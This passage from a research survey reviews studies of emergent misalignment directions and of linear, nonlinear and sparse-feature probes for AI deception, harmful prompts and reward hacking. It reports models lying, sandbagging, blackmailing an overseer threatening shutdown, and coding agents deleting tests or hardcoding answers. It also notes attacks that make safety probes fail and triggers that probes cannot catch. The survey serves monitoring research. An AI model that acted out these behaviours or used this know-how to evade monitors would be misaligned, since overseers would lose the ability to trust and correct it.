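Emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and then misbehaves broadly, seems a much better candidate for a unified representation. In the first demonstration, a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about other topics, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Training on the same code presented as material for a security course mostly didn't have this effect. Later experiments also produced broad misbehavior by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

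If such different kinds of training produce the same broad misconduct, they may all act on one internal variable. Two researchers, who signed their Alignment Forum post as Ed and Anna, tested this on versions of Qwen2.5-14B. They took a misaligned model's average activation on its misaligned replies and subtracted its average activation on its acceptable ones. Adding the resulting direction to the ordinary chat model's activations made up to 50% of its replies misaligned.

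They then took a direction from a model trained on medical advice and erased it from one trained on extreme sports, which reduced the second model's share of misaligned replies from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models therefore depended on much the same direction despite their different training data. This is stronger evidence than a probe that transfers between the models, which would show that a classifier can read the direction in the second model but not that the model uses it.

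Training also seems to favor general misalignment over narrow misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the researchers had to add a penalty to the training to get a model to give only the narrow kind of bad answer. The general solution fit the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances.

#### A subspace that exists before training

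Nadaf looked for the shared variable in a Qwen2.5-14B model that had not yet been trained to misbehave. The model read the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, any difference in activations came from the description. For each of four domains, including code and medicine, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference. The average overlap between domains was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with 0.0008 for random sets of directions.

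Erasing these directions throughout training cut the share of misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero. Erasing random ones left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the untrained model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of replies. The subspace therefore passes both tests, but the necessity result depends on when the directions are erased. When Nadaf erased them only after training, about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so they seem much less necessary for misalignment to persist than for it to develop.

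The intervention also reduced the narrow bad behavior from 90% to zero, so it may have kept the model from learning to portray any bad character, rather than stopping a narrow lesson from spreading into broad misconduct.

#### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether the models also share components. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved activations along that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

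Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model reduced the share of misaligned replies from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts, and all three misalignment directions came from one set of example replies written by the medical version, which probably made the directions, and so the rankings, more alike.

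### Evidence for more than one misalignment direction

Ed and Anna also trained a rank-1 adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. A rank-1 adapter only adds multiples of one fixed vector to the activations, so training it amounts to learning a steering vector. Theirs made the model broadly misaligned, yet the vector's cosine similarity with their general misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

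The vectors might still share the relevant direction, even though this looks like a second mechanism. If each has a cosine of q with that direction and they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is q². A value of 0.04 then gives q = 0.2. Each vector would have to be five times as long as one pointing exactly along the relevant direction to have the same component along it, and nothing in the training prevents that. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, 0.04 is also nearly three standard deviations above the cosine expected between random vectors.

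Ed and Anna tested this by erasing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector. The two have a cosine of only 0.04, so this removed 0.16% of the vector's squared length, yet misalignment fell by 30%. The small overlap evidently matters, though most of the adapter's effect doesn't depend on it. When they instead erased the direction from all the activations at that layer, misalignment fell by 76%. They also steered with each vector separately, and the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine of 0.42 with each other. The two vectors may therefore affect some of the same later processes despite their small overlap.

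#### When the training data are code

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the main evidence against one general direction. They point out that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. When they compared other kinds of training data, the agreement between directions largely disappeared.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
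|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

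The fifth row is especially informative because its two datasets contain the same bad advice and differ only in format. Changing the format also reduced the misalignment that training produced by about half, on average across the models and datasets. Answer length can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models appeared to recover after about 40 safe examples, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when the safe answers weren't longer than the unsafe ones.

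Low cosines alone would be weak evidence, but Li, Dai and colleagues also took the direction from the Olmo model trained on insecure code and erased it from the one trained on medical advice. Misalignment in the medical model rose significantly, whereas erasing that model's own direction reduced it. This is a counterexample to the idea that a misalignment direction from any such model will work on all the others.

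This doesn't fully establish that the two models misbehave through separate mechanisms. The insecure-code direction may mostly capture stylistic differences between that model's bad and good replies, and the part that causes misalignment may be small. A useful next test would be to train a model on insecure code while erasing Nadaf's directions, which overlapped across code and advice before any harmful training. If erasing them prevented misalignment for both code and advice, the two kinds of training would share a cause even though they leave different traces in the finished models.

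#### What a low cosine can show

In a draft posted on LessWrong, Hunter compared six directions from misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and concluded from the angles between them that misalignment has at least three mechanisms. The two directions from medical models had a cosine similarity of 0.85 (about 32°), and those from the financial and sports models had a cosine similarity of 0.75 (about 41°). The average medical direction was 100° from the average of the directions from models trained on profanity and on malicious replies.

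However, the steering results in the same draft don't fit three independent mechanisms. Hunter's directions were 57–64% effective on the models trained on harmful advice, but directions from those models were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's models. If the mechanisms were separate, neither set of directions should have worked well on the other models. But the transfer doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because the profanity direction might raise misalignment scores just by making replies hostile.

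A low cosine between two directions therefore shows only that they differ, which could be due to noise, style or an unrelated feature in one of them. A high cosine is also ambiguous, as shown by the 55 harm probes, which shared harmless prompts. A more informative test is to erase one subtype's direction and measure another subtype's behavior, then do the reverse, with random directions as a control. If each erasure stops both behaviors without otherwise damaging the model, the behaviors probably depend on something shared. If each erasure stops only its own subtype's behavior, the two are probably separate at the layers tested, though they may still converge in a later layer.

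## Comparisons of probe designs: several directions and nonlinear boundaries

When the subtypes of a behavior depend on separate directions, an operator can use a probe with several directions or a curved boundary. Comparing these designs with an ordinary linear probe also helps explain why linear probes fail on new subtypes. There may be no flat boundary that works, or there may be one that the probe didn't learn from its training data.

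### What each design can separate

In the table, h is the activation, and the last column lists the kinds of harmful subtype each design can separate from harmless cases.

| Design | Score | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled direction | w·h + b | Subtypes that all lie on one side of a flat boundary |
| Maximum of specialists | maxᵢ (wᵢ·h + bᵢ) | Subtypes on different sides of the harmless cases |
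| Gated specialists | Σᵢ gᵢ(h) (wᵢ·h + bᵢ) | Subtypes whose signal changes meaning with the context |
| Chosen subspace | w·(Vᵀh) + b | The same as a pooled direction |
| Quadratic | w·h + hᵀWh + b | Opposed subtypes, and combinations of two features |
| Small neural network | w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ | Almost any arrangement, with enough hidden units |
| Sparse features | w·z + b, where z holds k features computed from h | Subtypes that each have a feature of their own |

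The maximum flags a case if any specialist does. Unflagged cases lie below every specialist's threshold, in a region that is always convex. The maximum can therefore separate harmless cases from harmful ones on both sides, but not the reverse. For example, if harmless emails lay at x = −4 and x = +4 along some direction and obeyed requests lay at x = 0, no set of specialists could separate them perfectly, but the quadratic score 8 − x² could.

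A gate decides how much each specialist counts for a given activation. Its weights are usually

gᵢ(h) = exp(vᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·h)

The gate's weights are positive and add up to 1, so one specialist probe can have the most weight in conversations about weapons and another everywhere else. This design is a mixture of directions. However, the gate must also be trained on examples, and it can select the wrong specialist in a context absent from its training data.

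A linear probe still has a linear boundary when its input is projected onto a subspace. If the columns of V span that subspace, the probe's score on an activation h is w·(Vᵀh), which equals (Vw)·h and is therefore linear in h. The projection only limits the directions the probe can use, which can help if it would otherwise have used the excluded directions as shortcuts.

A full quadratic probe has millions of adjustable numbers, so researchers restrict W to a few directions:

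hᵀWh = λ₁(u₁·h)² + λ₂(u₂·h)² + … + λ_R(u_R·h)²

A positive λ raises the score at both ends of a direction, so the probe can detect subtypes that lie at opposite ends. Two squared terms are enough to represent the product of two features, because xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. A quadratic probe can therefore solve exclusive-or even if the model hasn't computed the product.

Each hidden unit in the neural network is a linear probe that outputs zero below its threshold, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then adds up the units' outputs with positive or negative weights.

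### Sixteen probes for sixteen types of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether it helps to match a linear probe to the type of lie. They took 16 types of deception from a published taxonomy and had a language model write an honest and a dishonest system prompt for each. For "counterfeit", the dishonest prompt is to make up sources, and the honest one is to cite only sources that exist. They trained the probes much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had, on activations from simple factual statements that followed either the honest or the dishonest prompt. The statements were the same for all 16 probes, so the probes differed only in their prompts.

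The researchers tested the probes on ten datasets of replies in which Gemma-2-9B lies under pressure, plays a role, spreads disinformation or deliberately underperforms.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on 150 labeled replies | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 |
| Trained on part of the test dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

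The improvement from matching depends almost entirely on the dataset. When the model was explicitly told to convince a user of something false, the generic probe scored 0.984 and the best-matched probe 0.985. On lies told under pressure about well-known facts, the score rose from 0.374 with the generic probe to 0.697 with the "pressure dishonesty" probe.

#### Choosing the best match after the fact

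Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of the 16 probes for each dataset by its score on that same dataset, so 0.797 is an overestimate. The smallest dataset has 54 replies, which gives an AUROC near 0.7 a standard error of about 0.07. If all 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.12 above average on that dataset. The real inflation is smaller because similar probes have correlated errors and the other datasets are larger, but the whole gain over the generic probe is only 0.108.

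To check for this, the researchers split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and was in the top three in 67%, so the matches are not mostly luck. These results only give ranks, however, and a fairer replacement for 0.797 would be the mean AUROC of the chosen probes on the second halves.

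The split also requires labeled examples from the dataset in question. With enough of them, the operator could train a new probe and reach 0.993, so choosing among 16 ready-made probes makes sense only when there are too few labels to do that.

An operator without labels would have to choose a probe by its name. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by generating a dataset for each of the 16 types, with prompts worded differently from those used in training. The probe with the matching name beat the generic probe on 12 of the datasets and ranked in the top three on 8. Chance would put about 3 in the top three, so the names are somewhat informative. But half of the matching probes missed the top three, so the researchers' view that the 0.797 ceiling is achievable in advance seems too strong. Like the training data, the generated datasets also contained instructed lies, which probably made matching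 easier than it would be for lies a model tells without instruction.

#### Fewer groups than labels

The researchers then compared the scores that different probes gave to the same replies. If two probes score every reply almost identically, they are probably detecting much the same thing. Grouping the probes by how strongly their scores correlated produced four groups of deception probes and a fifth containing seven control probes, for behaviors such as joking and role-play.

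| Group | Types | Average correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| 2 | Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure dishonesty | 0.53 |
| 3 | Backstab, hoax, pretense | 0.59 |
| 4 | Counterfeit | – |

A correlation of 0.85 means that two probes in the first group share about 72% of the variance in their scores, so an operator might need only one specialist for that whole group. Probes in the second group, with a correlation of 0.53, share only 28%.

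The groups don't follow the meanings of the labels. The dishonest prompt for forgery says to fabricate details or evidence, and the one for counterfeit says to make up sources or evidence. People would call these nearly the same lie, but counterfeit is in a group by itself, while forgery is grouped with evasion and white lies. An operator who divided deception into subtypes by intuition could easily train six specialist probes for one signal and none for another.

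The correlations may overstate how much the probes share. Natarajan and colleagues computed them over all ten datasets together, so differences between datasets in a feature such as reply length or tone could make several probes' scores rise and fall together. Correlations within each dataset would be more informative.

None of these experiments combined the specialists into one detector. An operator who ran all 16 and took the maximum would have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and so would get worse performance than we would expect from 0.797. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained separate linear probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation by agents that use tools, and also tested a combined detector. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on falsification and caught 56.8% of it when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns. The combined detector had an AUROC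 of 0.943 on all three behaviors and caught 35.9%. Combining may not have caused the drop, since concealment and equivocation may be harder to detect than falsification.

### Polynomial and neural-network probes on harmful prompts

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the quadratic probe to higher powers. Their score is

s = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The probe therefore uses 256 directions in addition to the linear one. They trained one power at a time and froze the earlier terms, so an operator can stop at the linear score when it is clear-cut and compute the rest only for doubtful cases.

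The task was to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training examples, many written to evade detection. The researchers set aside a fifth of the training data for validation and used a separate test set. They reported F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a probe detects with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Neural network, test | Polynomial, test |
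|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear one on every model, but never by more than 1.4 points on the test set. The linear probe's F1 was 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on the validation set. Part of that drop may come from a different share of harmful prompts in the test set, which affects F1 even if the probe is equally good. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe's advantage was 1.8 points on validation prompts and almost nothing on test prompts, so the extra structure it learned was mostly specific to the training data.

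Averages can hide larger gains on particular subtypes. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% for some categories of harmful prompt on some models, as we'd expect if only a few subtypes couldn't be separated from harmless prompts by a flat boundary.

The polynomial probe also did better on a different dataset, ToxicChat, which is a collection of real user messages. It caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Since the polynomial probe was better on both measures, a different threshold can't explain its advantage. On a dataset from OpenAI, both probes wrongly flagged about a third of the permitted texts, largely because that dataset labels harm by a different definition from the training data. A probe with any shape of boundary would need examples labeled by the new definition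 to correct for this.

The researchers used only large training sets. With small ones, they expect polynomial and neural-network probes to need stronger limits on their weights.

### A signal with the wrong sign

Moustafa and colleagues compared seven kinds of probe in the four Liars' Bench settings where their linear probe had transferred unevenly. They trained all but the last kind in the table on a separate dataset of fabricated and truthful replies. The averages cover all four settings and two layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column covers only false denials of hazardous knowledge, at the earlier and later layers.

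| Probe | Average AUROC | AUROC on denials |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.14, 0.13 |
| Difference of class means | 0.41 | 0.14, 0.19 |
| Projection onto a truth direction and a negation direction | 0.48 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.47 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.16, 0.12 |
| Linear, after asking the model whether it lied | 0.41 | 0.42, 0.12 |
| Linear, trained on each setting | 0.93 | 0.94, 0.95 |

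The average of 0.47 is close to chance because it combines scores well above 0.5 with scores far below it. On denials, where the AUROC is near 0.14, most of these probes distinguish lies from honest replies, but with the sign reversed. Moustafa and colleagues call this anti-transfer.

A toy example with two numbers shows why the quadratic probe didn't help. Let x be +1 if a reply makes confident claims and −1 if it is cautious, and let c be 1 if the topic is hazardous and 0 otherwise. Suppose ordinary lies are confident and ordinary honest replies cautious, while on hazardous topics the lie is the cautious denial and the honest reply is confident. The score

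s = x − 2cx

is then +1 for both kinds of lie and −1 for both kinds of honest reply. It is quadratic, and a gate that switches between x and −x would give the same result. But if the training data contain only ordinary topics, c is always zero and so is the product cx. Nothing in the data can set the weight on that product, and the fitted score is just x, which ranks every pair of hazardous replies backwards.

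Adding hazardous denials to the training data would let the quadratic probe learn the correct score. A linear probe restricted to x and c still couldn't learn it, because the arrangement is an exclusive-or. With only these two entries, a probe needs both the added data and a nonlinear boundary. Real activations have thousands of other entries, though, and a linear probe trained on the denials alone found a direction that worked almost perfectly, although it used activations from after a follow-up question. A pooled linear probe might find a direction that works on both topics. Moustafa and colleagues didn't train a probe on all four settings together, so their results don't show whether it would.

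They propose gated specialists as the next step. The example suggests that a gate would help only if it had been trained on the relevant contexts.

In a second experiment, on Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe did better than logistic regression, with an average AUROC of about 0.56 against 0.50. Most of the difference came from the denials, where the quadratic probe scored 0.54 and logistic regression 0.35. The quadratic probe avoided the reversed signal that logistic regression used, but it was still only slightly better than chance on the denials.

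### Probes on sparse features

Sparse autoencoders in principle suit a heterogeneous category well, because most of their features are zero for any given text. A feature that is exactly zero on harmless text adds no noise, so a probe could sum one such feature per subtype without the dilution that weakens an ordinary pooled probe. Opposed subtypes could each have their own feature.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested such probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. To choose the features, they computed for each one

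differenceᵢ = | mean of zᵢ over positives − mean of zᵢ over negatives |

and kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences, out of up to a million. They then fitted logistic regression to those. For comparison, they gave an imagined practitioner five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network on the activations themselves. The practitioner chose whichever did best on validation data. Adding the sparse probes to the choices slightly lowered average test performance, even though the practitioner picked them for 14 tasks. They didn't help on average with few examples, unequal classes or wrong labels either.

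On eight tasks with altered test data, such as prompts in another language, sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression on activations. For one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight features with the largest differences included one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024.

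Their method of choosing features may be especially unsuitable for heterogeneous categories, because a shortcut that all the subtypes share tends to outrank a feature that responds to only one of them. The difference of class means has the same problem.

Sparse autoencoder features are also imperfect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested them on artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes for individual features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. Moustafa and colleagues compared probes on activations with probes on sparse features, using real lies, and found little difference. On Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression averaged about 0.50 on activations and 0.48 on sparse features.

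### Restricting a linear probe to directions that transfer

A linear probe may fail to transfer because too many directions are available to it during training. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing lies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They first computed the principal components of the training activations (the directions along which those activations vary most) and kept the top 100.

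The researchers then searched for the components that transfer best. Starting from none, they added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the new dataset, refitting the probe on role-play each time, and stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. The search selected 8 to 15 components. They used labels from part of the new dataset for the search and measured the result on the rest.

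Finally, they tried to choose components without any labels from the new data. A language model read the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the difference and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. The model rated no component above 6 out of 10 in either of two runs, and gave 19 components a 6 both times.

| Probe | Insider trading | Underperformance |
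|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

All four probes in each column are linear, so a flat boundary that detects most underperformance exists in this model. The ordinary role-play probe missed it because training on role-play data produced a different boundary. Yoo and Skapars found that keeping only the components the role-play probe relied on most gave no better transfer than using the whole activation. Keeping only the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the underperformance data gave an AUROC below 0.5. The probe's weights still came from role-play data, so this may be another case of a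 useful signal with the wrong sign.

The third row is an upper limit, because choosing components by their score on the new dataset is a way of training on it. The second row is the practical result. It shows a large gain on insider trading and a small one on underperformance. Both gains come from one model and one training set. On a third target, where the model could confirm or deny its insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve.

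### Boundary shape or training data

So far, the training data seem to limit probes more than the shape of the boundary does. Natarajan and colleagues' linear probes were almost perfect when trained on each test dataset, but those trained on instructed lies scored almost 0.2 lower, even with the best match for each dataset. The researchers also trained 2,000 linear probes in different ways. The system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance on a validation set, and the layer, the factual statements and the choice of tokens for less than 3% each. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) likewise treats its comparison of eight published probes mainly as a comparison of training data.

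However, more varied training prompts don't always improve a probe. Cooney and colleagues retrained Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied prompts and tested it on 31 models that had been told or pressured to lie about trivia. The retrained probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original. Retraining raised balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model and lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 on another.

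Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probe designs using much more data. On new examples from their 28 families of falsehoods, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.925, and a small neural network with the same inputs had 0.956. Their transformer, which also takes more tokens as input, reached 0.998. The linear probe's disadvantage may be partly due to its training, because the highest learning rate they tried worked best and an even higher one might have worked better. When they applied the probes to agents with a hidden side task, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. On the largest, Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89, the neural network 0.94 and the transformer 0.98, so more flexible probes sometimes do better on unfamiliar data.

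They also varied the number of families while keeping the number of training examples fixed. With 39,000 examples, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This is some evidence against the view that coverage is what matters, but the result may instead reflect how the probes were trained and tested. Most of the training examples end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and on the agents the probes compared the activations for a "yes" and a "no" to a similar question. The probe therefore only had to detect a false answer about the agent's behavior, whatever that behavior was. The question may have made a varied category fairly uniform, so that adding more families helped little.

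*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that flexible probes can't solve the problem in general. Suppose a model misbehaves on inputs picked out by a pseudorandom function, a rule whose outputs no one can efficiently distinguish from coin flips without the key. A neural network could memorize the training examples, but predicting new cases better than chance would break the cryptography. The argument covers only the worst case, and according to the paper, nonlinear probes may succeed when the trigger is simpler. Payments, leaks and format changes are not pseudorandom. It is also unclear how far the limit applies to activations recorded after the model has worked out whether to misbehave, since they may already encode the answer.

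An operator can test whether a linear probe for a particular category is limited by its flat boundary or by its training data. If a linear probe trained on every known subtype does clearly worse on new examples of those subtypes than a more flexible probe with the same inputs and training data, the flat boundary is too simple, and a quadratic probe or a set of specialist probes is worth trying. If the two probes do about equally well but both miss a subtype left out of training, the operator needs training examples of that subtype or of something closer to it.

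## Tests of probes on several kinds of misconduct

Operators cannot collect training examples of misconduct that no one has anticipated, so they would like a probe that detects misconduct of any kind, including lying, sabotaging code and deliberately failing a test. Some researchers look for a single direction common to all misconduct. Others train separate probes for narrower internal signs that may recur across different kinds of misconduct, such as, hypothetically, an intention to hide something.

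### One direction or eighteen indicators

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested a single-direction probe on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then act on a harmful goal. The researchers trained the probe only on generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and "no". These pairs contained no information about the triggers or the harmful behavior, yet the probe predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 when the models would misbehave.

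This result may not reflect a universal direction for misconduct. The trigger largely determines whether a sleeper agent misbehaves, so a probe that detects the trigger's effect on the model also predicts the misconduct. An ordinary model in a tempting situation may or may not misbehave. Misalignment directions from models trained on bad advice also looked general until researchers compared them with directions from models trained on insecure code.

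In *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) divided misconduct into 18 "misalignment indicators", fine-grained thought processes that span different kinds of misconduct, and trained linear probes to detect them. An automated pipeline guided by high-level plans generated multi-turn conversations for the training. The researchers tested the probes on strategic deception, deliberate underperformance, self-preservation, covert code sabotage and sycophancy. The tests combined automatically elicited misbehavior, established benchmarks and natural harmless conversations.

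The probes had an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks unlike the training data, about as good as a strong language model acting as a judge. They also had a low false positive rate on harmless conversations, but if 18 probes each independently flagged 1% of these conversations, 16.5% would be flagged by at least one probe.

This is the best evidence so far that linear probes can cover several kinds of misconduct together, but it is weaker evidence about how the model represents them. An overall AUROC of 0.935 could come from all 18 indicators or mostly from two or three, and the second case would be closer to a shared variable for misconduct. Removing one indicator at a time and retesting each behavior would distinguish the two cases. As with deception probes, a low false positive rate on ordinary conversations doesn't show that the probes can distinguish a model that misbehaves in a tempting situation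 from one that doesn't.

### Recognizing a situation and predicting an act

Suppose an assistant finds compromising emails about the person who is about to shut it down, and it commits blackmail in 30 of 100 runs. A probe that detects only the situation would flag all 100 runs and could not tell which 30 will end in blackmail. As with injections, including ordinary conversations in the test would make blackmail look easier to predict than it is.

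*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tests whether internal signals predict harmful acts before they happen and reports negative results on three models.

On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a direction separated the activations of a fine-tuned model from those of the original with an AUROC of 1.000. At its threshold, the direction flagged none of 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe response, and none of 143 contexts from just before the assistant's turn. Every activation from the fine-tuned model counted as positive, whatever the model was doing. If fine-tuning shifts all activations by the same vector, a probe can therefore separate the two models perfectly by detecting that shift, without learning anything about misconduct. The lack of flagged cases also depends on the threshold, since unsafe continuations might score higher than safe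 ones while both remain below it.

The researchers wrote the beginning of an unsafe response for Llama-3.1-8B, read the model's activation at the last token they had written, and recorded whether the model continued the unsafe response. Probes identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for whether the model would continue reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another showed no gain in five of the six ordered pairs of domains.

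Recognizing the domain could account for much of a score like 0.801. Suppose there are three equally common domains, in which the model continues the unsafe response 95%, 80% and 55% of the time. A probe that detects only the domain would have an AUROC of about 0.75. But because continuing is the more common outcome in every domain, the probe would be no more accurate than always predicting that the model continues. It also wouldn't transfer to a new domain.

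One experiment on Gemma-3-27B used directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail through a tool. The model's positions along these directions made sense as emotions. However, when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, as they must be because attention only carries information forward. When an experiment compares a dangerous scenario with a safe one, a signal that appears before the act may therefore only reflect the different prompts. Early monitors are also limited, because if the model commits blackmail in 30% of runs from identical text, a probe applied to that text can at best estimate that rate.

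Steering along the emotion directions also looked less specific when Fomin and colleagues compared it with steering along learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. Random directions, the usual control, may be too weak a comparison.

Sometimes the prompt almost determines what the model will do. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a probe trained on behavior reached an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama from the last token of the prompt, on content absent from its training data. The scores for behavior changed by less than 0.01 when the probe read the response instead. When the situation determines the act this closely, a probe can predict the act by recognizing the situation, so the result doesn't contradict the 0.801. However, an attack designed with the probe in mind made the probe fail the paper's own standard in all ten instruction-tuned configurations tested.

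A detector for risky situations can be useful if it is described as one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) trains probes for this purpose, as a lower-compute alternative to monitors that have to read and reason about every conversation. An operator could use the probes to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

### Detectors trained on reward hacking

Reward hacking means that a model games its grader instead of doing the task. A coding agent might delete the test that exposes a bug, or write the expected answers directly into its program.

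Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They trained linear classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to tell which version had produced an activation. When they tested further versions that were not used to train the classifiers, the scores rose with the share of hacking examples in each version's training data.

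These labels have the same weakness as those for the Qwen direction, because they record which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer was a hack. The researchers did compare the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. On the versions trained only on hacks, F1 ranged from 0.78 to 0.96. But if 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.95, so we can't tell from these scores whether the monitor separates hacked answers from honest ones by the same model.

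In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled the acts themselves. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems over up to three turns. Their prompts permitted shortcuts, because under a neutral prompt only 0.9% of runs contained one. They had a language model judge most of the runs individually and used rules to label the rest. They then computed the AUROC separately for each problem, comparing its cheating and honest runs, and averaged the results. A probe therefore can't score well by recognizing which problems invite cheating.

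The main probe gives each token a linear score from the activations at two layers and averages the eight highest scores. Its AUROC was 0.987, and had already reached 0.949 three quarters of the way through the final turn.

The choice of training label strongly affected how well the probes detected attempted shortcuts. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the probe's AUROC was 0.981 when the researchers trained it on attempts and 0.650 when they trained it only on successful exploits. The same change lowered the AUROC of another set of linear probes from 0.962 to 0.303. Most attempts fail (the test data contained 2,478 attempts on these problems but only 333 successes), so training only on successes teaches a probe to classify most cheating as harmless.

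A classifier using 22 simple features of the finished files reached 0.985, so the activations add little once the code is complete. They may still contain information that the wording doesn't. When the researchers trained the model to avoid a word-counting detector, it learned to cheat without writing telltale comments, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. A probe on the activations still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

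Reward hacking itself turned out to be a varied category. When some kinds of shortcut were left out of training, detection scores stayed at 0.99 for shortcuts inside the solution but fell to 0.76–0.82 for tampering with the tests. In a different coding environment, the main probe scored only 0.634, while a probe that learns which tokens to weight scored 0.917.

### A "going badly" state before the cheating

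The detectors above learn from examples of hacking, but *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) used none. The researchers had three models write 1,774 short stories in which one of 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or debugging a program, went well or badly. The stories could not name emotions or state how the task was going. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story and called the resulting direction task badness.

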